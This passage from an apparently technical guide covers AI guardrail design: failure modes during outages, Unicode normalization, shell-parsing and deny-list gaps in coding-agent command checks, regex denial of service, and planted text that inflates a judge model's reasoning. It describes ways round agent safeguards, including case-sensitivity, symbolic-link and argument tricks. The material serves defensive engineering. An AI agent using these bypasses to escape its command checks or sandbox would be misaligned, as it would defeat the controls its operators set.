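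The new proxy was fail-closed in effect, though apparently nobody had chosen this. The old one replaced the missing verdict with a number that customers' rules treated as genuine, so it was neither fail-open nor fail-closed. The same could happen in a guardrail whose score starts at zero and stays there if the classifier never runs. If zero means "harmless", every message passes. A separate value for "no verdict" prevents this if the code that reads the score handles it.

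Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal by 17:06. The fault was hard to diagnose because only part of the database had received the change at first, so good and bad files alternated. The network kept recovering and failing, and Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected an attack. Most customers couldn't log in to the dashboard to change their settings, because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that was down. Guardrail developers should make sure the controls for repairing or disabling a guardrail still work when it fails.

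In December, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identified two places where better defaults would probably have spared customers. The code that read the file could have fallen back on a set of validated settings, and the proxy could have let traffic pass when the bot module failed. By May 2026, Cloudflare had adopted a general order of preference. Its systems now use the last configuration that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If that is impossible, they fail open or closed, depending on what engineers have chosen for each case. The engineers chose to have the bot classifier fail open.

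### Availability or refusal

Failing open suits a bot filter because a few hours of extra bots will usually damage a website less than a few hours offline. Cisco's *Fail modes* makes a similar case for DefenseClaw, which inspects the prompts and tool calls of coding agents. In Cisco's view, disabling a developer's tool because the gateway is restarting is worse than a brief gap in inspection.

Refusal also creates security risks. An attacker could shut the product down on purpose, and people who can't work will look for ways around the check. If someone switches the guardrail off in a hurry, it can easily stay off. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected organizations, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services and whether emergency changes had become permanent.

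The case for refusal is strongest when the harm is irreversible. PolicyGuard's designers argue that a missed leak exposes data permanently, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. AISIX's developers also moved toward refusal. Before version 0.11.0, their gateway let requests through by default when a check's service was unreachable. Refusals also draw attention to the fault, because users complain when a product stops working but may never notice a missing check.

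Both arguments depend on what the traffic can do, so one answer rarely suits a whole product. Cisco bases its recommendations on the type of installation. It suggests failing open on developers' laptops and build servers, and reserves full refusal for regulated services that several customers share. Yet a coding agent on a laptop may be able to delete files and read passwords, so the type of installation is a poor guide to the potential harm. Cloudflare's AI gateway bases the decision on the administrator's policy. If the classifier doesn't respond, the gateway refuses the request when any category of harm is set to "block" and lets it through when the categories are only set to "flag". This is a sensible default, because an administrator who chooses only to flag violations has already accepted that the content will get through.

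### Between letting through and refusing

A product has other options while a check is down. The simplest is to keep using the last settings that worked, as Cloudflare now does. Cloudflare says its device software also keeps enforcing locally stored policies when it can't reach the company's management systems. This helps with a bad update or a lost connection to the source of the rules, but not when the classifier itself is down.

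A simpler local check, such as AISIX's keyword filter, can stand in for a remote classifier, but the rest of the product may then treat the weaker check's approval as equal to the classifier's. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a medical triage system for Kinyarwanda text that used a keyword matcher whenever no trained model was available. In a test, the matcher missed most of the critical cases and sent them to the routine queue with a confident message. The developers do not state exact rates because nobody had committed the script that produced them, so the figures cannot be reproduced. They reasoned that a wrong classification was worse than none, because nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged. They removed the matcher, and the system now returns an error that tells staff to triage the patient by hand.

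A team that wants a local substitute should test it on the same examples as the main classifier. If the substitute misses much more than the main classifier, the product can still use it to block content, but shouldn't allow anything risky just because the substitute didn't flag it.

Another option is to reduce what the product can do. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, rejects ordinary actions when the authorization check fails but still allows a small set of pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or asking a person for help. Refusing everything isn't always safest, because a robot that refused every command might keep hold of someone's arm. The paper also says the controller must not execute the model's raw command when the check crashes. In the shop, the assistant could still show opening hours and delivery times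 from fixed pages but not cancel orders.

Actions that can wait, such as a cancellation or an outgoing email, can go into a queue until the check is available again. This doesn't work for a live conversation. The queue must not run an action before a check has approved it, and the product should confirm that the action still makes sense, since an order may have shipped while its cancellation was queued. The queue also needs a retry limit, because a message that crashes the check will crash it again on every retry. After a few failures, the message should go to a person.

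The queue also needs limits on its size and on how fast it releases requests. When Cloudflare restored its systems, the backlog of login attempts, together with retries, began to overwhelm the dashboard and caused a second disruption. Releasing queued requests gradually keeps a recovering check from failing again.

### Choosing by the harm

Developers should decide what happens when a check cannot run separately for each route in the coverage table, starting with the worst thing a single unchecked request could do there. If the harm would be serious or irreversible, the product should refuse or queue the request. If the harm would be small and easy to undo, and outsiders can't make the check fail, letting the request through is reasonable as long as the product records it for later monitoring. In most other cases, a substitute check or reduced functionality is suitable.

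A rough calculation helps with borderline cases. Let *p* be the probability that a request arriving during the failure is harmful and that the check would have stopped it, *H* the cost of that harm, and *C* the cost of refusing a legitimate request. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose refusing a harmless request costs the shop €2 in lost business, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Refusing saves money only if the average harm from a harmful request exceeds about €20,000. A rude answer costs far less, so the shop could let ordinary chat continue. But if attackers cause the failures, far more of the affected requests will be harmful. If half are, refusing saves money once the average harm exceeds €2. The estimate of *p* should therefore come from the requests on which the check fails, not from all traffic. The calculation is of little use for harm that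 money can't compensate for, such as an injury, and the product should refuse in those cases.

For its assistant, the shop could let questions through when the off-topic check cannot run, but queue cancellations. It would hold back a receipt's text until the check for planted instructions had examined it, because whoever wrote the receipt may also be able to make that check fail.

### Switching the check off

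A reviewer can test this by switching the check off and seeing what the user receives. The test should use a message that the check normally blocks, because a harmless message will get an answer under either policy. It should run on a copy of the product rather than the live system.

Stopping the check's server tests only one kind of failure. To test others, the reviewer can replace the server with a small program that replies too late, returns a score outside the permitted range, or sends text where the product expects structured data. The reviewer can also test a setup error by putting an invalid model name or access key in the configuration. With Fiddler, stopping the server would produce a refusal, suggesting that the product fails closed, but a timeout inside the detector would still let the message through.

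Here too, the reviewer should look at what reached the model and tools. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* points out that a successful response from Google's platform with no sign of a block doesn't prove that screening took place, and advises counting skipped checks separately from clean results.

LiteLLM waits up to 30 seconds for Gray Swan by default, so a customer might wait that long and still receive an unchecked answer.

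If the product refuses, the error should distinguish a failed check from a policy violation. LangWatch returns code 503 when its gateway can't reach the check or the check is too slow, but a crashed evaluator returns the same 403 code as a real violation, with a different message. An operator who counts 403 codes could mistake a broken evaluator for a surge in attacks. LiteLLM had the opposite problem before version 1.88.0, when it reported every guardrail block as an internal server error. Customers need the distinction too, because an error that blocks a harmless question should tell them to try again later, not accuse them of breaking the rules.

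Reading the configuration can't replace this test. Cisco's DefenseClaw still has an old failure-mode setting for each coding agent. Administrators can edit it, and it is set to "closed" by default, but the scripts that enforce the checks ignore it. They use a different setting, which is "open" by default. Someone who relied on the old setting would believe that the product blocks actions it can't check, but by default it allows them.

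## Making the check read what the next program will read

Even when a guardrail runs on time and returns a verdict, it can approve something it never examined, because another program reads the content afterwards and may interpret it differently. The verdict is valid only for the exact characters or data structure that the guardrail compared with its rules. In *ParseGap*, a study of coding agents, Li (2026) writes that a gate's decision "governs only its own reading of a command".

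Network engineers faced the same problem in the late 1990s. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, pointed out that a security monitor has to predict how the receiving machine will treat each packet. They defeated all four commercial products they tested by making that prediction fail. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a device that removes ambiguities from the traffic before it reaches the monitor or the receiver. A guardrail layer can likewise remove ambiguities from text before passing it to the check and the next program.

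### One letter, two spellings

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number called a code point, can represent é as one code point for the whole letter or as two, one for a plain e and one for the accent. The two forms look the same on a screen, but a program that compares their code points treats them as different. If the shop doesn't want its assistant to discuss a competitor called Café Luna, a filter that stores the name in one form would miss it in the other.

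Normalization fixes this. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* describes four standard forms. NFC uses composed characters where possible, such as the single-code-point é, and NFD splits them up. After either conversion, both spellings of "Café Luna" consist of the same code points, so an ordinary comparison matches them. NFKC and NFKD also remove smaller distinctions, such as that between a superscript 2 and an ordinary 2. The Consortium recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers, especially where security is a concern.

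The conversion only helps if the product does things in the right order:

1. Decode the content. Text often arrives with some characters written as codes, as in web addresses and JSON strings. The product should undo every encoding that a later program would undo.
2. Normalize the result. This has to follow decoding, because decoding can produce either spelling.
3. Run the check.
4. Pass on exactly the text that the check approved.

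Developers can easily get the last step wrong. A gateway that checks an extract, as LiteLLM's does, still has the original request in memory and may forward it instead of the extract. If the extraction code changed a spelling in the original, the model then receives unchecked text. A later program that decodes the approved text again causes the same problem.

A check may also compare a more heavily simplified copy, as LiteLLM's keyword filter does when it converts text to lower case. This is safe for refusing content, since the worst outcome is a false positive. Approving content this way is unsafe because, if an item matches an allow-list only after simplification, the next program may treat the original as something other than the allowed item.

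Most applications build a prompt from several pieces, such as the developer's instructions, the customer's message and the text of a receipt. Joining normalized pieces can produce text that is no longer normalized, because an accent at the start of one piece can combine with the last letter of the piece before. The product should normalize and check the assembled text. Normalizing text twice is harmless, so a component can normalize its input even if an earlier one may already have done so. Joining also erases the boundaries between pieces, which is why Azure asks applications to mark where each document begins and ends.

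A reviewer can confirm the order by having the product log a hash (a short fingerprint) of the text when the check reads it and again when the model or tool receives it. If the hashes differ, a step in between changed the text, and the reviewer should find out which one.

### What normalization costs

Normalization removes some distinctions that carry meaning. NFKC turns 5² into 52, which is unacceptable in a mathematics tutor. Unicode includes certain Chinese characters for compatibility with older character sets, and even NFC replaces these with their standard counterparts. The differences in shape are small, but they can matter to someone whose name uses the rarer form. Unicode can now record these shapes with variation sequences, but older text may not use them. Converting to lower case causes trouble in Turkish, where dotted and dotless i are different letters.

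A product can limit the damage by passing on NFC text and using the stronger forms only for an extra comparison that can block the text. It can also keep the customer's original spelling in its records, as long as no later program acts on that spelling.

Normalization can also make text longer. In the worst case, NFKC expands a string to 11 times its size in UTF-8 and 18 times in two other encodings, so a length limit has to apply both before and after normalization. Similarly, as the traffic normalizer in *Network Intrusion Detection* removed more ambiguities, it needed more memory, ran more slowly and altered the meaning of more of the traffic.

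Normalization leaves some differences in place. The Latin letter a and its Cyrillic look-alike remain distinct in all four forms because Unicode treats them as different letters. Recognizing a disguised, translated or misspelled word requires a classifier or a separate table of look-alikes.

### File names, letter case and links

File names are harder to compare than ordinary text because the file system determines which names refer to the same file. Apple's older file system, HFS+, stored names in a variant of NFD. Its successor doesn't enforce this, but the Mac's file manager still splits accented letters. A program can therefore save a file whose name contains é as one code point and later read the name back with é as two. A guardrail that protects files by name has to normalize both the name in its rule and the name in the request.

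Letter case caused a more serious flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor stops the agent from changing certain configuration files. According to MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-59944, versions up to 1.6.23 distinguished capital from small letters when checking for these files. Windows and macOS ignore the difference by default, so a name Cursor treated as new could refer to a protected file. Instructions hidden in content the agent read could lead it to change that file, which could let an attacker run code on the developer's computer. The record gives a severity of 8.1 out of 10. Version 1.7 fixed the flaw. According to Lakera, the security company whose researcher Brett Gustafson reported it, Cursor now normalizes paths and ignores case when comparing them.

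A month later, GCVE's *Cursor's Sensitive File Modification can Lead to NTFS Path Quirks* (2025) listed another flaw affecting sensitive files in Cursor. NTFS, the usual Windows file system, has its own alternative ways of writing a path. Developers who add one conversion for each reported flaw will keep discovering new spellings. A more reliable check uses the operating system to find which file a path leads to, then applies the rule to that file.

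A symbolic link is a small file that points to another file, so a program that opens the link gets the other file's contents. The two names may have nothing in common, so normalizing them won't reveal the connection, and the check has to follow the link. In Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, users can write deny rules for files that the agent must not read. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026), the record of CVE-2026-25724, says that versions before 2.1.7 did not strictly enforce these rules for files reached through a link. If the agent had access to a link to a forbidden file, it could read the file. Version 2.1.7 fixed this, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) adds that users on standard automatic updates received the fix.

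The flaw has a score of 2.3 in the official record and 7.5 from GitLab, under different versions of CVSS. GitLab assumes a high loss of confidentiality, which is more accurate for someone whose deny rule protected passwords or access keys.

Anthropic's current documentation describes a sound way to handle links. Claude Code checks both the path the agent requested and the file it leads to. A deny rule applies if either one matches, but an allow rule applies only if both do. When Claude Code can't work out where a path leads, for example because links form a loop, its file tools refuse the operation.

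A link can also change after the check has approved it, so Claude Code's tools confirm that the path still leads to the same place when they open an approved file. These protections took many releases to get right. Before version 2.1.268, for example, a deny rule that named a folder through a link did not cover the folder's real path.

These rules apply to Claude Code's own file tools and to the file commands it recognizes, but they don't apply when the agent runs a script that opens the file itself.

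### How a shell reads a command

Coding agents do much of their work by writing commands for a shell, a program that interprets typed commands and starts other programs. In most of these agents, a guardrail checks each command before it reaches the shell, then allows it, refuses it or asks the user.

A shell rewrites a command before acting on it. If a command contains an asterisk, for example, the shell can replace the asterisk with the names of all the files in the current folder. The guardrail reads the asterisk, while the program that finally runs receives the file names. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) describes this rewriting, called word expansion, as a subtle four-stage process. Expanding one part of a command can also require running another. A guardrail that reads only the text therefore can't always determine what the shell will do with it.

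Li measured how much this matters in eight production coding agents. Li passed each test command to the agent's unmodified checker and, separately, ran it in Bash, a common shell, inside an isolated container. Monitoring software recorded which programs started and which files changed. Li counted a violation when the checker allowed a command whose recorded effects broke the policy. Developers can use the same method on their own products. It compares the guardrail's decision with what the command did, so it doesn't depend on a second program's interpretation of the text.

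Some violations occurred because the checker and the shell split the text into commands differently. For example, a bug in one parsing library hid part of the input from two agents' checkers.

In other cases, the checker correctly identified which program would run but not what that program would do with its arguments. Many programs for displaying or searching files also have options that write a file or start another program. Each of the eight checkers allowed commands of this kind, in 9 to 47 of the 55 test cases. A perfect shell parser would not have prevented these violations, because each program interprets its own arguments after the shell has parsed the command.

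In one agent, a matching allow rule also switched off the operating system's sandbox. The sandbox alone had prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases, but with the allow rules in place, 39 of the commands ran without it. Approval and confinement should be separate decisions, so that a mistake in one doesn't remove the other.

Li then had two current models propose commands in the real products. Prohibited effects occurred with all 16 combinations of agent and model, including 14 in which the user had configured rules to restrict the agent. The prompts asked for the test commands directly, so the results show that these guardrails can fail but not how often attackers succeed. With one of the models, 12 of the 46 trials produced no prohibited effect, but in nine of those the model never tried to run a command, so the guardrails prevented the effect in at most three trials.

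Li reported the new defects to the vendors on November 22, 2026, with 90 days to fix them, and withheld the details. Until the vendors release fixes, operators of coding agents should not rely on a command check alone to stop an attacker.

Public records also suggest that these flaws are common. Li counted 171 advisories about bypassing shell command approval between July 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 113 concerned the open-source agent OpenClaw and the other 58 concerned ten mainstream agents. SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GuardFall, a survey by Adversa AI, found that 10 of 11 popular open-source agents had a gap between the text their guard inspected and what the shell ran.

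### What a deny rule can express

Suppose a guardrail did divide every command exactly as the shell does. A deny-list would still have a weakness, because its rules describe what commands look like and not what they do. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, state this formally. A deny rule *r* is a predicate, a function that takes a command *c* with its arguments *a* and returns true or false. A deny-list *L* blocks the command if at least one of its rules returns true:

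*L* blocks (*c*, *a*) if *r*(*c*, *a*) = true for some *r* in *L*.

The author of the list, however, wants to prevent an effect, such as the deletion of a file. Chen and Lin define an operation *o* as a function that turns the state of the machine before the command, *s*, into the state afterwards:

*s*′ = *o*(*s*).

The rule has access to *c* and *a* but not to *s* or *s*′. Two commands with no words in common can produce the same change, so a rule that matches one may not match the other. A list fully blocks an operation only if it blocks every command on the machine that can perform it. If it blocks only some of them, the operation is incompletely blocked.

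To find out how often this happens, Chen and Lin collected 1,709 deny-lists with 13,332 rules from public GitHub projects that use Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or the open-source agent OpenCode. They considered seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying a file, and changing its permissions or its owner. A language model read the documentation of each program on a standard Linux system and suggested how the program might perform these operations. Their software ran each suggestion in a sandbox and checked whether it worked, for example by planting a marker in a file and looking for it in the output. When a suggestion failed, the model had up to five attempts to repair it.

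Among the lists that blocked an operation at all, between 69.0% and 98.6% missed at least one command that could perform it, depending on the operation. For lists from popular projects, the share was somewhat lower for some operations but never below 44.4%. Every bypass in the results worked in a test, but the model may have overlooked others, so the true figures could be higher.

The number of missing commands varied much more. Lists that tried to block file reading were missing about 217 commands on average, compared with 54 for deletion and 3 for permission changes. The average list was missing 180 commands across all the operations it tried to block. This is lower than the figure for reading alone, presumably because many lists don't try to block reading.

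Less popular commands were more likely to be missing from the lists, which suggests that authors often didn't know about them. Versatile commands, which could perform several of the seven operations, got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. Chen and Lin suspect that authors leave versatile commands out deliberately because agents need them for legitimate work. In that case, completing the list would make the agent less useful.

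The study infers what each list's author wanted to prevent from what the list blocks, and some authors may have wanted to prevent less. A rule against the usual command can be enough for an author who only worries that the agent will delete a file by mistake. Anthropic says its own rules cover the form of a command that Claude usually produces, and that a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". An incomplete list offers much less protection against an attacker, particularly when the project publishes the list with its code.

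Most agents ask the user to approve commands that are on neither the deny-list nor the allow-list. This is a weak second barrier because users approve 93% of such requests, according to Anthropic figures that Chen and Lin cite.

Chen and Lin assume that the software applies every rule flawlessly, so their finding is separate from flaws like CVE-2026-25724, where the user's rule named the right file and Claude Code failed to enforce it. Updating the matching code can fix that kind of flaw but can't supply a rule that nobody wrote. A reviewer therefore needs to try each rule against other spellings of the same path or command, and also check whether the rules would prevent the harm if the software enforced them perfectly.

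### Parsing once

The most direct remedy is to have only one program interpret the command. Li's design, ShellPlan, translates a command into a structured plan that lists the programs to start, their arguments and the files they will use. It checks this plan and then starts the programs from it, without passing the command text to a shell. ShellPlan supports only part of Bash and rejects commands that use the rest.

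Li compared it with three alternatives on ten models. The alternatives included a language-model judge that reviewed each command and the rule-based checker from Roo Code, one of the eight agents.

| Guardrail | Successful attacks (of 90) | Harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Rule-based checker | 56 | 84 | 2.11 ms |
| Language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6.06 s |
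| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

ShellPlan stopped every attack but also interfered with more legitimate work than any other guardrail. Most of this loss came from the four smaller models, which completed 18 of their 40 harmless tasks, compared with 33 without a guardrail. The six frontier models completed 56 of 60, often by rewriting a refused command in a form that ShellPlan accepts.

How many ordinary commands a strict parser refuses also depends on the agent's habits. In one collection of recorded real programming sessions, ShellPlan accepted 343 of 456 steps that only read files. In a second collection it accepted none of 108, because the agent began every command by changing folders, which ShellPlan doesn't support. A team should therefore replay its own agent's past commands before adopting a strict parser. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a guardrail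 for supercomputers that also refuses any shell construct its parser doesn't model, and each site can measure in advance how many commands this would affect.

Li designed both ShellPlan and the tests, so an independent evaluation could find worse results. Two audits of earlier versions found 14 security flaws in ShellPlan itself, and the final version still has a known gap in how it protects version-control data when the agent is allowed to write files. Correct parsing alone was not enough. An early prototype that didn't check the arguments of individual programs allowed 32 of the 55 cases in which ordinary utilities write files or start other programs.

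Using the same parsing library in several places is a weaker version of this remedy. The checker may then agree with other checkers, but the shell still reads the original text with its own parser.

### Structured arguments

Many products don't need a shell. The shop's assistant can cancel an order by calling a function with one field, the order number. The function has no command to interpret, and the check can require a whole number and confirm that the order belongs to the customer.

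The check and the function can still read structured data differently if they parse a tool call's arguments with different software. For instance, they may get different values for a field that appears twice. The product should parse the arguments once, reject duplicate fields and give the function the parsed values that the check approved.

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) tested a guardrail that judges an action by its type, the objects involved and the places their paths lead to after any links are resolved. When separate software has to produce this description from a shell command and can't determine every effect, it reports the command as undecidable. In the test, 25 of 65 commands had effects outside their permitted area without the guardrail, and none did with it. The guardrail blocked no harmless commands.

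This is a small test by the system's own developer, but Jing also lists the guardrail's limits. It can't carry information from one statement to the next, resolve a symbolic name without a path, or detect effects outside the file system. Testing also showed that two components producing the same type of action gave one field different roles, so the guardrail reached opposite decisions on the same request depending on which component had described it. Developers therefore have to agree on what each field means as well as on its format.

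A tool with structured fields may still start a command-line program, which could treat a value from the model as one of its own options. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* recommends starting the program without a shell and marking where the options end and the values begin. (RCE, or remote code execution, means an attacker can run code on someone else's machine.) The security company considers such tools much safer than a list of approved commands, but less safe than a sandbox.

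### Allow-lists

An allow-list avoids the problem that Chen and Lin measured, because it blocks every command that isn't on it, including obscure ones nobody thought of. But a list of program names permits everything those programs can do, including the options that write files or start other programs. Trail of Bits considers this approach fundamentally flawed without a sandbox. A safer list also specifies which options and how many arguments each program may receive. ShellPlan has such specifications for 20 common utilities, and someone has to write one for each additional program the agent needs.

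Stricter lists interrupt users more often. Li gave the checkers 161 harmless commands that only read data and 316 that did more. Two of the vendors' checkers wrongly allowed only 2 of the 316, but they stopped 17% and 23% of the harmless commands to ask for approval. Among the checkers Li configured with the same policy, those that stopped fewer than 4% of the harmless commands wrongly allowed 12 to 53 of the others. ShellPlan stopped about 7% and wrongly allowed none. Interruptions also weaken security, because people who see many harmless requests tend to approve the next one without reading it.

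### Limits below the parser

A sandbox can enforce a limit without interpreting the command. If the operating system forbids writing outside the project folder, the write fails no matter how the command is phrased or which program attempts it. Anthropic recommends its sandbox for file and network restrictions that must not depend on a command's text. The limit has to come from the operating system or a similar layer, because a filter that searches code for forbidden text, like the one in LiteLLM's guardrail sandbox, can also misinterpret its input.

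A sandbox can't check the purpose of the actions it permits. A coding agent has to change files in its project, so its sandbox will usually let it damage them too. Li tested one agent's sandbox in the mode that allows such changes. The sandbox protected the project's version-control data but permitted all 20 test changes to ordinary files, as intended. A sandbox around the shop's assistant also couldn't check whether a customer wanted to cancel an order. That requires checking the structured request or asking the customer to confirm.

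The shop can handle cancellations with structured functions and run the code that extracts text from uploaded receipts in a sandbox. A team building a coding agent should start with a sandbox that no approval can switch off. It can then add an allow-list that covers arguments, and refuse or ask about any input that the parser can't fully interpret. A deny-list is still useful against the agent's most likely accidents, as long as nobody relies on it to stop an attacker.

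## Limiting the time and computing a check can use

A check that reads the right text can still deny service to legitimate users, either by using so much computing that other requests have to wait or by blocking harmless work. Developers can cap how much a check examines, but the product may then handle input beyond the cap differently, sometimes by letting unchecked content through. Any of these problems can arise by accident, and an attacker can often cause them with a single input.

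### How a short pattern can occupy a processor

Many pattern filters use regular expressions. The standard regular-expression engines in Python and JavaScript, in which much guardrail code is written, work by backtracking. When one way of matching the text fails, the engine returns to its last choice and tries another. This is usually fast, but *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) explains how it can become slow, using a pattern that looks for any text, then any text again, then an equals sign, then any text.

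Given the three characters x=x, the engine first matches all of them to the first "any text". The second "any text" can match nothing, but no character remains for the equals sign. So the engine goes back and frees one character from the first part. The second part then matches that character, which again leaves none for the equals sign. The engine keeps redistributing characters between the two parts until the equals sign is free, and it finishes after 23 steps.

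With two x's after the equals sign it needs 33 steps, with three it needs 45, and with twenty it needs 555. These four figures fit the formula

*steps* = *n*² + 7*n* + 15,

where *n* is the number of x's after the equals sign. Doubling a long input therefore roughly quadruples the work, and 10,000 x's would take about 100 million steps. The second "any text" adds nothing to the pattern's meaning, so deleting it would avoid most of these retries.

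A failed match usually takes more steps than a successful one, because the engine must try every alternative before it can report a failure. Small changes to a pattern can also affect the number of steps. Acunetix, a web security company, reports 5,353 steps for a slightly different pattern on the text with 20 x's. If a pattern puts one repetition inside another, the number of steps can double with every added character, so a text of 30 characters can take about a billion steps.

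### Cloudflare's outage of July 2019

On July 2, 2019, a pattern with this weakness took down Cloudflare's web traffic for 27 minutes. An engineer had written it for a new rule in the company's web application firewall, which inspects requests to customers' websites much as a guardrail inspects prompts. At 13:42 UTC, an automatic process sent the rule to the whole network within seconds. Processors handling web traffic worldwide reached nearly full load, visitors saw error pages, and Cloudflare's traffic fell by as much as 80%.

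The rule was running in a monitoring mode that blocks nothing. That mode protects users from false positives but not from the time and computing the check uses, because the rule still runs on every request.

Cloudflare's tests had confirmed that the firewall blocked the attacks in a large collection of requests and let the rest through, but they had not measured processor time. The tests' total running time didn't rise either, so apparently none of the requests triggered the retries. Engineers had also mistakenly removed the firewall's safeguard against excessive processor use a few weeks earlier, during a rewrite meant to make the firewall use less processor time. A test of the safeguard would have exposed the mistake.

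At 14:02, the engineers proposed switching the firewall off worldwide, but they couldn't do it until 14:07 because the outage had also disabled the login system for their control panel. (A similar dependency locked customers out of the dashboard in 2025.) Traffic was back to normal by 14:09. Cloudflare's other protections kept working, but customers had no firewall until 14:52, when the engineers were sure of the cause and turned it back on. To keep a product running, operators may therefore disable a check that uses too much computing power.

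Cloudflare restored the lost safeguard and inspected all 3,868 rules for similar patterns. It also planned to test every rule's performance and to release rule changes in stages, except during active attacks. Guardrail teams face the same tradeoff between a fast release and a staged one when they add a pattern to block a new jailbreak.

### Engines that never go back

Cloudflare also decided to replace its pattern engine with either RE2 or the Rust programming language's engine, whose running times are both guaranteed to grow only in proportion to the length of the text. Such an engine reads the text once. After each character, it updates a list of all the places in the pattern that the text so far could have reached. Because it follows every alternative at once, it never returns to an earlier choice. For a pattern with *m* parts and a text of *n* characters, it makes at most about *m* ×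 *n* updates.

These engines lack two features that such a list can't support. One is the backreference, which matches an exact repeat of earlier text, such as any word typed twice in a row. The other is lookaround, which makes a match depend on neighboring text, for example to find "card" only if "birthday" doesn't come before it. Few guardrail rules need either feature. When one does, the pattern can find the candidates and a few lines of code can test the extra condition.

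Even with the guarantee, a check can take a lot of computing if it has thousands of rules or a single rule with large repetition counts. A product therefore still needs to limit the length of messages and, if customers can write their own patterns, the size of those patterns.

Processing time can also grow too fast in code that contains no patterns. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix in version 2.1.90 of Claude Code for the handling of large pieces of streamed data, which had taken quadratic time. A gateway that scans streamed answers could easily have the same problem. If it rescans the whole answer whenever a new piece arrives, it scans 500,500 pieces' worth of text for an answer of 1,000 pieces. Scanning overlapping windows instead keeps the amount of scanning proportional to the length of the answer.

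### Guardrails that reason before judging

A language model acting as a judge also uses a varying amount of time and computing. Many such judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and longer reasoning takes more time and tokens. An agent can't safely act until the judge has finished, and it may need a verdict before every action.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, tested whether an outsider could make this reasoning longer. Their attacker could not see or change the guardrail, its instructions or the user's task. The attacker could only plant text in places such as web pages, files or messages, and the attack worked only if an agent read it. On eight guard models, planted text made the reasoning 13 to 63 times as long as harmless text of the same length did. They also tested six earlier techniques for slowing down language models on one model, and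 none made the reasoning more than 1.2 times as long. The attack can succeed even if the judge eventually reaches the right verdict.

The researchers also tried the attack on four kinds of working agent. The longest delays were 18 times normal for an agent that operates a desktop computer, 36 times for a coding agent, 131 times for a web-browsing agent and 148 times for a system of several cooperating agents. Typical delays were shorter. The coding agent's reasoning was on average 5.5 to 26 times as long as usual, depending on where the attack text was placed. It isn't clear how many tasks these averages cover, because the paper describes 20 programming tasks but its results table lists only three for each location.

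A normal check in the coding agent took about nine seconds, or 138 seconds over a task with 15 actions. Zhou and colleagues say that the attack raises the total to more than 59 minutes. That figure equals the normal time multiplied by the highest average slowdown, so it looks like an estimate rather than a measurement. The planted text also stays in the project and can slow down later sessions, including those of other developers.

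Some of the models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, were already old at the time of the study, so the exact multiples may not apply to newer judges. Upgrading the judge is still not a reliable fix, because the researchers found that more capable models could produce even longer reasoning.

When several agents share a guardrail service, a slow check for one agent also delays the checks waiting behind it. Suppose a service can run ten checks at once and each takes one second, so it completes ten per second. If one check in a hundred takes 148 seconds instead, the average rises to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 148, or about 2.5 seconds. The service then completes only about four checks per second, a slowdown that affects every customer.

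None of the remedies the researchers evaluated solved the problem. Filters in front of the judge missed the planted text because it was fluent prose. A hard limit on tokens only replaced the delay with a failed check, which causes harm whether the product fails open or closed.

So a token limit can't protect the agent that read the planted text, but it can still protect the other agents. If the service in the example stops every check after two seconds, the average check takes 1.01 seconds under the same attack, and the service still completes 9.9 checks per second. The attacked agent may fail to finish its task, but the others hardly slow down.

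A product can also limit the time and computing its checks use by calling the reasoning judge less often. A classifier that returns only a label uses about the same amount of computing for every text of a given length, though it is more likely than the judge to miss an attack that depends on context. The product could run the classifier on every action and call the judge only for actions that could do serious harm.

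### When a check blocks legitimate work

The planted text in the coding agent also changed the judge's risk ratings. The judge rated none of the agent's actions as high-risk without the text, but with it rated some harmless actions as medium- or high-risk. Those ratings would have blocked legitimate development work, so the check could deny service through its verdicts as well as its delays. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025), first released in October 2024, had already shown that adding about 30 characters to each user request made Meta's Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of requests.

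A product can also cut off its own responses without any attacker. In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT was soon able to write it again. A few other names kept causing the error, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements ChatGPT had made about him. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy.

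A filter on a name affects everyone who shares it. This one also ended the whole answer instead of leaving out the name. When an assistant does that, an outsider can keep it from summarizing a document by putting the name in the text. AISIX's default of rechecking the whole conversation carries a similar risk.

Developers can reduce the damage by blocking the smallest unit that contains the problem. If a receipt triggers a filter in a shop's AI assistant, the product can discard the receipt's text and let the customer continue the conversation. If an answer contains a protected name, the product can replace the name. The records should also show which document or message caused each refusal. A sudden rise in refusals caused by one web page suggests an attack or a faulty rule, and an operator can exclude the page while investigating.

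### The subcommand limit in Claude Code

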